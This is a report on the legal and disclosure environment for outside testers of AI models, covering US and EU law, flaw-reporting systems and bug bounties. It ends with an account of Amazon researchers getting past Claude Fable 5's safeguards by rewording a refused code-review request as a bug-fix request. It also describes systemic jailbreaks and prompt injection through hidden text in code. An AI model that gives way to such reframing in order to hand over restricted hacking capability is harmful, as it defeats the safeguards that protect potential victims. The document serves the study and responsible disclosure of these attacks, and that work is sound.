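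Companies can also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, though they usually must show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Other laws apply to what a model produces, regardless of how the tester obtained it. US law on child sexual abuse material has no general exception for research, so a tester who gets an image generator to produce such material could be committing a serious crime.

### The Justice Department's policy on good-faith research

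In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. Its announcement, *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, defines such research as accessing a computer solely for "good-faith testing, investigation, and/or correction of a security flaw or vulnerability". According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research*, the policy also rules out charges in several other situations that *Van Buren* had called into question, such as when someone merely breaks a website's terms of service.

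The main difficulty for AI testers is the phrase "security flaw". A way into someone else's account is clearly a security flaw, but a chatbot's tendency to give women worse career advice is a fault that probably doesn't count as one. In an April letter, HackerOne (2024) warned that the policy might leave out tests for bias, discrimination, toxic content and misinformation. Jailbreaks are harder to classify because they defeat a safeguard, as a security attack might, but the harm comes from what the model then writes.

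Jones reports in *Ethical hackers handed lifeline in controversial US cyber crime review* that the digital-rights group EFF objected to other parts of the policy. EFF said that requiring people to act "solely" in good faith would exclude a lot of real research. A tester may want to make a product safer and also hope for a bounty or a publication. EFF also criticised the department for allowing charges against an outsider who continues after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. It would have preferred a rule that only people who defeated a technical restriction could face charges.

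Even a tester who fits the definition has no right to rely on it in court. In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), Disclose.io, which encourages organisations to publish rules for reporting flaws, quotes the department's statement in the policy that it does not create any legally enforceable right or benefit. The department can withdraw the policy, which doesn't bind state prosecutors or companies that want to sue.

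The department has shown some interest in closing the gap. In October 2024, HackerOne (2024) praised the department for supporting protection for people who report safety and security problems in AI models. Federal News Network's *DoJ revising vulnerability disclosure framework to encourage AI red teaming* describes another step, but that framework advises organisations on how to receive reports and doesn't govern whom prosecutors charge. Johnson reports that, as of January 2026, the department had issued no further guidance on how its charging policy applies to AI.

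### The failed request for a copyright exemption

Section 1201 bans people from bypassing the technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Copyright can protect the software that AI models run on, so researchers worried that getting past a model's controls might violate the ban. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses on the advice of the head of the Copyright Office. According to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024), supporters of an exemption must show that the ban will more likely than not hinder lawful uses over the next three years.

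Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption that would let people bypass access controls on generative AI platforms to study built-in biases, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). At a meeting in August 2024, the Hacking Policy Council, which is an industry group, and a group of academics asked the Copyright Office for a broader exemption. They wanted it to cover research into whether AI is trustworthy, as well as whether it is secure or safe, according to the council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024). Shayne Longpre, lead author of the 2024 safe-harbour proposal, was one of the academics' two representatives. This research would include tests for discriminatory or sexually explicit output, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* (2024).

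The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, which the Office must consult, supported the request to enable this research. The Office nevertheless recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian followed its advice in October 2024. The researchers had shown that they faced obstacles, but IPWatchdog reports that these came from companies' terms of service, not from the ban on breaking digital locks. An exemption from section 1201 would not have stopped companies from closing researchers' accounts. Law360 reports that the Office said its refusal was not a judgement on whether the research was worthwhile.

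The reasoning behind the refusal also helps testers. The Office said that common AI testing techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201, which is why the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* treats the decision as partly good news. That seems fair, since a user who types a cleverly worded question has not decrypted anything or gained access to the program's code. But a court could disagree with the Office, and the reasoning does little to help someone who breaks encryption to copy a model's files.

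The next round is under way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) announces ten classes of proposed new or expanded exemptions. It does not list them all or mention AI research, so it is not evidence that the Office has reopened the question. Supporters must file their first comments by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027. New exemptions would take effect in October 2027.

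An older exemption for good-faith security research will probably be renewed. It appears in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*, and the Office intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which it will examine further. Renewal can't widen an exemption, so anyone who wants this one to cover research on biased or harmful output has to file a new petition with new evidence. The exemption is also not a defence under other laws, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

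### What the new state laws leave out

In August 2026, Disclose.io reviewed ten bills on advanced AI from seven states. California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut had enacted theirs. The laws in California and Connecticut are in force, and those in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. All four apply to large developers, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. None of the laws creates an offence that a researcher could commit or contains a safe harbour for good-faith research.

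This omission fits the pattern that *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds among state proposals. The more ambitious ones failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. Many large developers already had safety plans, but few offered safe harbours.

Disclose.io focuses mainly on people who use AI for security research, such as a consultant who asks a model to interpret a scan of a hospital's network. This work overlaps only partly with research on AI, in which the model is the target. The consultant and a jailbreaker may both trigger a filter for cyberattacks, but the consultant has the hospital's permission to test its network, while the jailbreaker usually lacks permission from the model's provider.

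The laws could affect the consultant indirectly, because a developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse an ambiguous request. Most of the bills set a very high threshold for harm. California's law, for example, concerns incidents with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and no authorised test of a hospital network comes close to that. But a developer can't tell from a single request how much damage might follow, so it may block any request that uses the same skills. Disclose.io presents this as an inference and notes that companies were refusing such requests before the bills existed. To show whether the laws made any difference, someone would have to compare refusals before and after them.

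Some bills would give developers more reason to refuse than others. A Michigan bill, which has not passed, covers any cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", whether the attacker is a criminal or a consultant with a signed contract. California, Illinois and New York cover cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. This excludes most work by people but could include an automated scanner running a test that its target has approved.

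Connecticut has the most careful definition of "cyberattack." It covers only access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that damages data or a system or makes either unavailable. So a test that the hospital has approved is not a cyberattack, and the developer doesn't have to plan for it as one.

This protects the consultant less than a safe harbour would. The definition limits what the developer must guard against, but the developer can still block the consultant's requests or close the account under its own terms. A safe harbour would forbid the developer from treating approved research as misuse. As a compromise, Disclose.io proposes adding a sentence to each bill saying that nothing in it requires developers to restrict good-faith research on systems the user has permission to test. A developer could still refuse, but its lawyers could no longer cite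 the law as the reason.

Connecticut's definition may not help someone testing the model itself. It depends on authorisation, which an uninvited tester doesn't have. Most jailbreaks would still fall outside the definition because they don't damage data or stop a system from working, but that would be true even if it didn't mention authorisation.

Draft guidance from NIST comes closer to what uninvited testers have asked for. It recommends that developers support researchers they have vetted and offer a safe harbour to outside safety researchers who act in good faith. But the guidance is voluntary, and NIST has not published a final version since comments on the second draft closed in March 2025.

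### What the EU code promises evaluators

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, contains a promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the code to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, but Meta refused. The code's chapter on safety and security applies to the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk".

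Before releasing such a model, a company that has signed must run its own tests and also get qualified independent outsiders to evaluate the model. The company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any.

After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market. They should also get the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the models' written reasoning. Unlike an ordinary account, this access lets an evaluator compare responses to the same request with and without safeguards and begin to work out which layer failed. The company chooses the evaluators but has to publish its criteria, and it may not train its models on their tests without permission.

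Companies that sign also agree not to take legal or technical action against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find. That covers both lawsuits and account suspensions, the two threats Longpre and colleagues wanted companies to give up. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's private data, endanger the public or use their findings to threaten others. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 working days.

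The promise is strong, but it appears to cover only evaluators the company has accepted. Someone with an ordinary account would have to apply first, and the phrase "an adequate number" leaves the company much discretion. An evaluator who suffered retaliation would probably have to complain to the EU's AI Office, because the company made its commitment under the code, not in a contract with the evaluator. Still, having to publish selection criteria makes it harder for a company to exclude its critics without giving a reason.

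The code doesn't change European criminal law either. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to make it a crime to intentionally access computer systems without right, at least in serious cases where the intruder gets past a security measure. Whether a chatbot's refusal training counts as a security measure is debatable, and the answer could differ between countries. A company's promise would help an evaluator show that they had permission, but an uninvited tester would have no such evidence.

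### Voluntary tests for the US government

In the United States, government testers also depend on the companies' agreement. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that called for a framework for testing whether advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finished the framework by the order's deadline. The tests take place before a model's release, and the government invites companies to take part but can't compel them. In August, officials were still discussing the next steps.

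The framework gives government testers a recognised way to access a model before its public release, but no right to test it. A company can decline if it dislikes the terms. The framework also covers only hacking, so a company could cooperate fully without letting anyone check its model for bias or advice on self-harm.

A testing agreement between the government and a company gives other outsiders no legal protection. It doesn't authorise a university student to run the same tests, and an executive order can't change the CFAA or cancel a company's contracts with its users. Outsiders could benefit indirectly if the government published its methods or hired independent testers to run the tests.

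Only Congress could give testers a nationwide legal defence. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would not do so. Disclose.io found no provision on security research in it. As of late August, the two committees responsible for the bill had not scheduled a hearing. The bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in the areas it covers. It might therefore block a state safe harbour, since a law forbidding companies to suspend researchers would arguably impose such an obligation.

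Some state lawmakers are considering formal roles for outsiders. A bill before New York's senate would set up an accreditation system, and another would have the state's regulator consult researchers when it writes minimum standards for developers' safety plans. Disclose.io warns against making accreditation the only way to get access to a model.

### One researcher under these laws

Suppose the doctoral student from the earlier example, who asks a chatbot in Amharic about overdoses, lives in the United States, uses her own paid account and sends all her questions by hand. The company forbids uninvited safety testing and has made no promise to protect researchers. She finds that the chatbot often gives dangerous advice and publishes the result.

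She has probably not committed a crime under the CFAA. The company gave her an account, she used it to ask questions, and she took nothing from another customer. To charge her, a prosecutor would have to argue that the ban on testing made her access unauthorised. *Van Buren* makes that argument difficult, and Justice Department policy discourages it.

The policy's protection for security research is less certain to cover her. Bad medical advice in Amharic is a safety problem, but she didn't break into anything, and a prosecutor could reasonably say she found no security flaw. Her best protection is that she probably didn't break the law, so she may not need the exception.

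Copyright law poses little risk to the tester, because she didn't break a digital lock. The exemption that the Librarian of Congress refused in 2024 would have settled any remaining doubt about section 1201, but it would not have helped her much, because the company could still have closed her account.

The company's strongest claim against the tester is for breach of contract. It would have to prove what the breach cost it, which may be difficult if she sent a few hundred questions from an account she paid for. It would also struggle to recover damages for embarrassment caused by a truthful report. Publishing adds little legal risk as long as she describes the results accurately and has not signed a confidentiality agreement. The First Amendment strongly protects truthful speech against government punishment, but it doesn't require a private company to keep her as a customer.

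None of the four state laws punishes or protects her. The federal testing framework doesn't protect her either. The EU code might, if the company had signed it and accepted her as an evaluator, but she never applied. Her legal position would change if she tested differently:

| What the student does | Likely effect under US law |
|---|---|
| Asks questions from her own account | Breach of contract, with little risk of prosecution |
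| Signs up under a false name | Another breach of contract, but probably still no crime |
| Opens a new account after the company bans her and tells her to stop | A hacking claim becomes much more plausible |
| Gets the chatbot to reveal another customer's conversation | Possible hacking claim, though accidental discovery would help her defence |
| Breaks into the company's servers to copy the model | Serious risk under both hacking and copyright law |

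The third row is the hardest on honest researchers. If an automated system closes a student's account, she may open another just to finish her study. That could turn a minor breach of contract into something the company's lawyers could call hacking, even if she asks the same questions as before. She would be safer appealing the ban or asking her university to approach the company.

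## Reporting flaws and deciding what to publish

Even when testing is legally safe, the tester has to decide whom to tell about a flaw and how much to publish. In computer security, people usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means telling the affected parties first and agreeing with them on when to publish. Several groups are now trying to adapt this practice to AI.

### Coordinated disclosure in software

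Someone who finds a software flaw sends the maker a private report with enough detail to reproduce it. The report is kept private so that a patch can reach users before attackers learn about the flaw. The maker confirms the flaw, writes a patch and agrees a publication date with the finder. On that date, the maker releases the patch with a public notice. The notice usually has a CVE number, an identifier that lets everyone refer to the same flaw. Finders often set a deadline, such as 90 days, after which they publish even if the maker has done nothing.

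When a flaw affects several makers, a coordinator such as CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University may contact them all, which can be a lot of work. *Before you file that AI bug report, OpenAI has some advice* (Otto, 2026) describes how a research group working with OpenAI found a flaw in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. OpenAI then helped the PHP Foundation confirm the flaw, write a fix and coordinate its release with many other organisations. Michael Aiello, an OpenAI security executive, admitted that this had not gone perfectly. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since drawn up a five-stage plan based on the PHP case, in which a program's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

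### Where AI flaws differ

Disclosing a software flaw is easiest when it affects one company's product and a single patch fixes it. Many AI flaws affect several companies' products and have no single patch. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (April 2025) is a single notice about two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' chatbots. DeepSeek, one of the companies, responded that it would continue to improve its model's protection. Software makers normally name the version that contains a fix, but AI companies often can't, because extra training or a stricter filter may make an attack work less often without removing the weakness behind it.

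Some jailbreaks work only some of the time. Suppose one works on 5% of tries. A company that tries it once will probably see it fail and may close the report. The company would need 59 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. If the company then changes its safeguards and the jailbreak fails 60 times in a row, the success rate has probably fallen below 5%, but the jailbreak may still work occasionally.

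Companies can change a hosted model without telling users, so someone who finds a flaw may not be able to reproduce it a week later or tell whether the company fixed it.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. It found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws, and only 17% made clear which AI flaws they would accept reports about.

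### The March 2025 proposal

In March 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by 34 researchers in fields including machine learning, law and security, proposed a disclosure system for general-purpose AI. Two of them, Longpre and Appel, summarise it in the blog post *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

The proposal has three main parts. One is a standard flaw report, in which the finder names the system, records when the flaw appeared, explains how to reproduce it and lists the policies it violates. If the flaw is in a model's output, the finder should also measure how often relevant prompts produce it. This would help with the jailbreak that works 5% of the time, because the company would know to try it more than once.

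The researchers also wrote a checklist for outside testers. They recommended that companies publish rules of engagement, offer a legal safe harbour to testers who follow them, accept anonymous reports, and let finders stay in touch while the company works on a fix. They want companies to accept reports about safety and trustworthiness as well as security, which would cover many of the flaws that existing bounties exclude.

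The third part is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports and send them to everyone affected. That could include the companies that supplied the training data, the model's developer and the websites that host copies of the model. A single finder would struggle to identify all of them, because companies often build products on somebody else's model without saying so. Timing also matters more when models share a flaw, because a jailbreak published after one company fixes it may still work on other companies' models.

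### What the FLARE-AI study found

Some of the same researchers later built a reporting tool called FLARE-AI. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first compared 12 existing or proposed reporting systems. Four belonged to AI companies, and the rest to security organisations, incident databases and similar bodies. Between June and August 2025, they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people from AI developers and 14 academics.

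Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. Nine had some way for a report to become public, and eight had a process for sharing reports with other organisations. The shortest form had 7 fields and the longest had 53. These are some of the systems:

| System | What it accepts | Total fields | Required fields | Anonymous reports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security form | Vulnerabilities | 7 | 4 | No |
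| Anthropic's security form | Vulnerabilities | 9–20 | 5 | Yes |
| Google's AI form | Vulnerabilities | 10–12 | 8–9 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities | 19 | 7 | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | 23–29 | 13 | Yes |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Security incidents | 28–45 | 18–20 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents | 53 | 15 | No |

The count of eight systems that share reports probably overstates how much companies cooperate. It includes Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's security forms, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

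Many AI researchers didn't know that these reporting systems existed or which one to use. Even those who found the right company could have trouble following its rules. Google, for example, describes four kinds of prompt attack, but its reward programme covers only three. The reporting systems also sort flaws and harms into different categories, so a report written for one doesn't easily fit another.

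People who file reports wanted short forms, while those who receive them wanted more detail. Companies said they needed to know which version of a model had failed and whether the person had used the website, the API or another company's product. Most forms had a field for the model's name but not for these details. Recipients also wanted to know whether a flaw was already public, since that makes it more urgent, but only CERT/CC and Google asked for this.

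Sending sexual images of children, even as evidence, may be a crime. Few of the systems warned people about this.

FLARE-AI's form begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the last question is yes, the form stops the report and directs the person to the proper authorities. Otherwise, the form shows only the questions that apply, up to about 30, of which six are required.

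Security researchers tested early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found, and the designers fixed confusing terms and added missing options. This is reasonable evidence that people can use the form. Longpre and colleagues leave it to later work to find out whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. The people they consulted came mainly from North America and Europe, so the form may suit researchers elsewhere less well.

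### One jailbreak and three companies

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that works on chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic has a security form, Google has an AI form, and OpenAI has a form for reporting harmful content.

Under the old route, she first has to find the right form at each company. Two of the forms are for security vulnerabilities and may not cover her jailbreak, so she may have to look for another channel. If all three companies accept it, she faces between 31 and 47 fields and describes the same attack three times. She also has to negotiate a publication date with each company. If she stops after the first report, the other two companies may never hear about the jailbreak. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

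If FLARE-AI were fully working, she would fill in one form and name the three chatbots. The software would produce a machine-readable report and suggest sending it to the three companies and CERT/CC. She could change the list of recipients before sending the report.

Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains how CERT/CC would then handle the report. Its experts would review it and, if it seemed serious enough, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They could also issue a CVE number and a public notice. They might find a fourth company with the same weakness, which the researcher could easily have missed.

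FLARE-AI's creators released it as a demonstration on 1 July 2026, when it could deliver reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. A researcher can already use it to prepare a single report for all recipients, but has to send it to most of them herself.

FLARE-AI is designed to deliver reports and doesn't store them by default, which makes it a poor target for thieves looking for unfixed flaws. It also means that, even once the system is finished, somebody else will have to follow up on reports and settle disputes about timing. CERT/CC can do this for security flaws. But if the researcher had instead found that the three chatbots gave dangerous advice in Amharic about overdoses, her report might have gone only to the companies, and nobody would have been responsible for making them coordinate.

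A more powerful central body might not solve this either. The US government has started a programme, Gold Eagle, to coordinate fixes for software flaws. Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

### How much of an attack to publish

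A company needs the full attack to repair its model. Other researchers also need it to check that it worked or find out why. But publishing it could help people cause harm, especially if the company has no reliable fix.

The organisers of the 2026 contest on planted text published few of the successful attacks. Dziemian and colleagues built a benchmark from 2,679 of them, with at most nine for each combination of model and scenario. They published the software for running the tests and 95 of the attacks, about 3.5% of the benchmark. All 95 had worked on Qwen, an open-weight model, and failed on every closed model tested. Participating companies received the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models, while the UK and US government institutes received everything. Others can ask the organisers to run the full benchmark for them.

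The public set excludes every attack known to work on a closed model. This protects users of those models fairly well, but it also withholds the attacks that would teach outsiders most. To find out why some attacks work on many models, a researcher would need to change them piece by piece and see when they stop working. Researchers can use the public set to check the scoring on Qwen and examine what happens inside that model, but not to check how the closed models ranked. If the organisers ran the full benchmark for them, they would get a score but no explanation of it.

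The arrangement can also leave companies unaware of attacks that work on their models, a problem FLARE-AI is meant to solve. The attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 often worked on other companies' models too, but they belong to Anthropic's share of the data. OpenAI would see one only if a contestant had also used it successfully on an OpenAI or open-weight model. The government institutes have the full set and could warn the other companies, but the organisers don't say whether the institutes do so.

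The nonprofit evaluator Transluce uses different rules for different flaws. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (August 2026) treats universal jailbreaks and other severe weaknesses much like software flaws. Transluce normally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days, but may allow more time if the developer is making a real effort to fix the problem. It may also warn other developers whose systems could be affected.

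For most flaws in a model's behaviour, such as flattering users or handling mental health badly, Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice. It considers whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make one in time, and whether secrecy would protect the public. This is sensible, because people can get bad advice from a chatbot without any special skill, and publishing the flaw lets them choose a safer product. Transluce may also withhold advance notice from developers that retaliate against researchers, which gives companies some reason to treat testers well.

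The rule for universal jailbreaks is harder to apply. Transluce defines a security vulnerability partly by whether it has a specific and feasible fix, but universal jailbreaks often have none. A 60-day delay gives a company time to block the known version, but a skilled attacker may still be able to adapt it after it is published. Transluce can withhold details that would do more harm than good, and will probably need to do so for the most dangerous jailbreaks.

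Open-weight models make the decision even harder because nobody can patch every copy already downloaded. Transluce gives this as a reason to withhold especially dangerous material. The contest organisers, however, chose an open-weight model, Qwen, for their public examples. Both choices are defensible. Anyone can already attack Qwen at home as often as they like, so 95 more examples add little, but instructions for making a weapon would be dangerous whichever model produced them.

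Besides limiting misuse, keeping attacks private helps with testing fixes. Companies can train their models to resist known attacks, so Transluce reserves the right to withhold some, even from the developer, to check whether a fix works more generally.

Some security experts think secrecy has lost much of its value. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argues that attackers no longer need to read a published report because they can ask an AI model to find the same software flaw. This argument is strong when applied to jailbreaks that a random search can find with little effort. It is weaker for the attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5, because contestants rarely succeeded in about 12,000 attempts on that model.

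For attacks like those, the best compromise is probably to share the full set with independent researchers who agree to keep it private and publish only what they learn about why the attacks work. The government institutes would be better placed to choose these researchers than the companies whose models failed. Some attacks might still leak, but sharing them with a few dozen known researchers is much less risky than letting anyone download them.

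### The cost of sorting reports

Every report takes somebody time to check, and AI has made reports much cheaper to write. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a free program for transferring data that has billions of installations. His *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) quotes the security company Contrast Security on an AI scan that cost $315 and reported 3,560 possible flaws in one large application. At 30 minutes each, engineers would need 1,780 hours to check them, which would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

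GitHub, which hosts code for more than 180 million developers, faced a sharp rise in weak reports to its bug bounty program. Some described attacks that could not work in practice. Earlier in 2026, the company began requiring a working demonstration of each flaw. It still welcomes reports that people write with AI, as long as they have checked the results. Minor findings now earn company merchandise instead of money.

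GitHub also rejects many reports of prompt injection. If someone asks an AI tool to read untrusted code and hidden text in the code misleads the tool, GitHub generally considers this the user's responsibility. This policy saves staff time, but it excludes attacks much like those the 2026 contest paid people to find.

In July, GitHub (2026) announced a permanent invitation-only programme with faster replies and higher pay. It also lowered its public rewards for reports made from 27 July.

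| Severity of the flaw | Public reward | Invitation-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub previously paid anyone who found a critical flaw $20,000 to $30,000 or more, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). Newcomers can now send up to four reports before they have to show a good record. They can qualify for the better-paid private programme by finding one critical flaw, two high-severity flaws, four medium or seven low. Four valid medium findings would therefore earn a newcomer $8,000 and a place in the private programme, which would have paid $30,000 for the same findings.

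curl went further and stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026, after what Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, calls a flood of junk. By April the junk had nearly disappeared, but reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, which was itself more than double the rate before. Ending the payments may have put off careless reporters. AI tools were also improving during those months, so the change in quality doesn't show how much the payments mattered.

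Better reports can take longer to handle because staff can't dismiss them at a glance. Stenberg says that each one takes hours or days to assess, and that people running the same tools often send duplicates. At a conference in Washington that Otto covered, Aiello said that most AI-written reports probably describe real bugs, but that maintainers don't have time to work out which ones matter, and some have stopped accepting reports altogether.

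An open invitation to report AI flaws could produce the same overload. FLARE-AI makes reporting easier, but it can send one report to many organisations, which could multiply the work of checking. If 1,000 reports each went to 12 organisations, and each organisation spent 30 minutes on every report, the checking would take 6,000 hours. If a coordinator checked all 1,000 first and passed on only the 100 it confirmed, the total would fall to 1,100 hours. That saving is a strong argument for paying a coordinator, though the coordinator would need enough staff and access to the models.

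GitHub's limits would be harder to apply to AI flaws because they depend on a reporter's record, while FLARE-AI allows anonymous reports to protect people who fear retaliation. A jailbreak is also more complicated to demonstrate than most software flaws. The demonstration should include repeated tries and a count of the failures, and judging whether the answers are dangerous may require expert knowledge.

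Companies can still accept reports from strangers despite these burdens. A company could review the first few reports from every newcomer, ask for the full conversation and how often the attack works, and reply fastest to people whose earlier reports were sound. It should judge those earlier reports by whether the flaws were real, even if they fell outside its own priorities. Otherwise, someone who reliably catches a model giving bad medical advice in Amharic might never be taken seriously.

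## The outside test that took Claude Fable 5 offline

In June 2026, the US government acted within about a day on a report that researchers at Amazon had got past some of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. Companies can take weeks to check such a report. The government's response led Anthropic to withdraw the model from all users three days after releasing it.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Fable was open to the public and relied on safeguards to block its hacking skills, so anyone who got past all of them would in effect have Mythos.

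### From release to withdrawal and back

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the events mostly from unnamed sources on both sides. Amazon called officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June and shared a report on the jailbreak. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the planned release several times and that nobody had objected.

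The two sides describe Friday differently. An official said the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company learned in a 1 p.m. call that it had 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", and received no further details. Anthropic received a written order at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

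The order imposed export controls that required Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. CNAS describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model.

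On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" is striking because American companies don't formally need government approval to release a model. A person familiar with the events had already told Axios that the order amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime".

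### What the Amazon researchers did

The fullest public account of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounty. Anthropic showed her the report privately and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable, Mythos and an Opus model to review the code for security issues, and Fable refused. When they asked the models to fix the code instead, Fable complied. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the answers into scripts for testing the repairs.

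Anthropic adds that in one case Fable wrote code demonstrating how someone could exploit a flaw.

If the code stayed the same between the two requests, as Moussouris's account implies, the wording made the difference. This partly explains the failure, since it suggests that the safeguards reacted more to what the user said they wanted than to what the answer would contain. It doesn't show which safeguard let the second request through. The test is also weak evidence about whether an attacker could use the technique to find serious unknown flaws, because every flaw in the code was already known.

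Amazon is an unusual outside tester. It is a Glasswing partner, and Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more. It is unclear from the published accounts whether Anthropic had agreed to this test, or whether Amazon told Anthropic about the flaw before telling the government.

### How serious the jailbreak was

The administration's case rests partly on who reported the flaw, a source it called a "highly credible trusted partner", according to CNAS. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the government's account on X the day after the order, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. Sacks said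 the government then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. He also rejected Anthropic's view that the flaw wasn't serious, arguing that it could let people operate what he called a cyberweapon.

Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness". This person thought the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the flaw or paused access. Sacks was summarising conversations with people inside and outside government, so his account is second-hand. The credibility of the source supports the claim that Fable answered as the researchers reported, which Anthropic accepts, but it does little to show how much harm the answers could do.

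In its statement on 12 June, Anthropic said the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak", but it had read a report that it believed was the basis for the order. Anthropic later tested less capable models on the same material. Some, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, could write the same exploit demonstration.

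Moussouris goes further and argues that the researchers didn't bypass anything that matters. Defenders need to ask a model to fix a file, explain the fix and write tests for it, so in her view Fable worked as it should. Her view calls for some caution because Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, although in an *Atlantic* article quoted by Willison (2026) she says the company isn't paying her. She also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and has long experience with export controls on security tools.

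She described the researchers' purpose less mildly in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, saying they wanted to get past Fable's safeguards and have Mythos, the underlying model, look for flaws. The two remarks could both be true, because the researchers may have tried to reach Mythos's skills and ended up with ordinary bug fixes.

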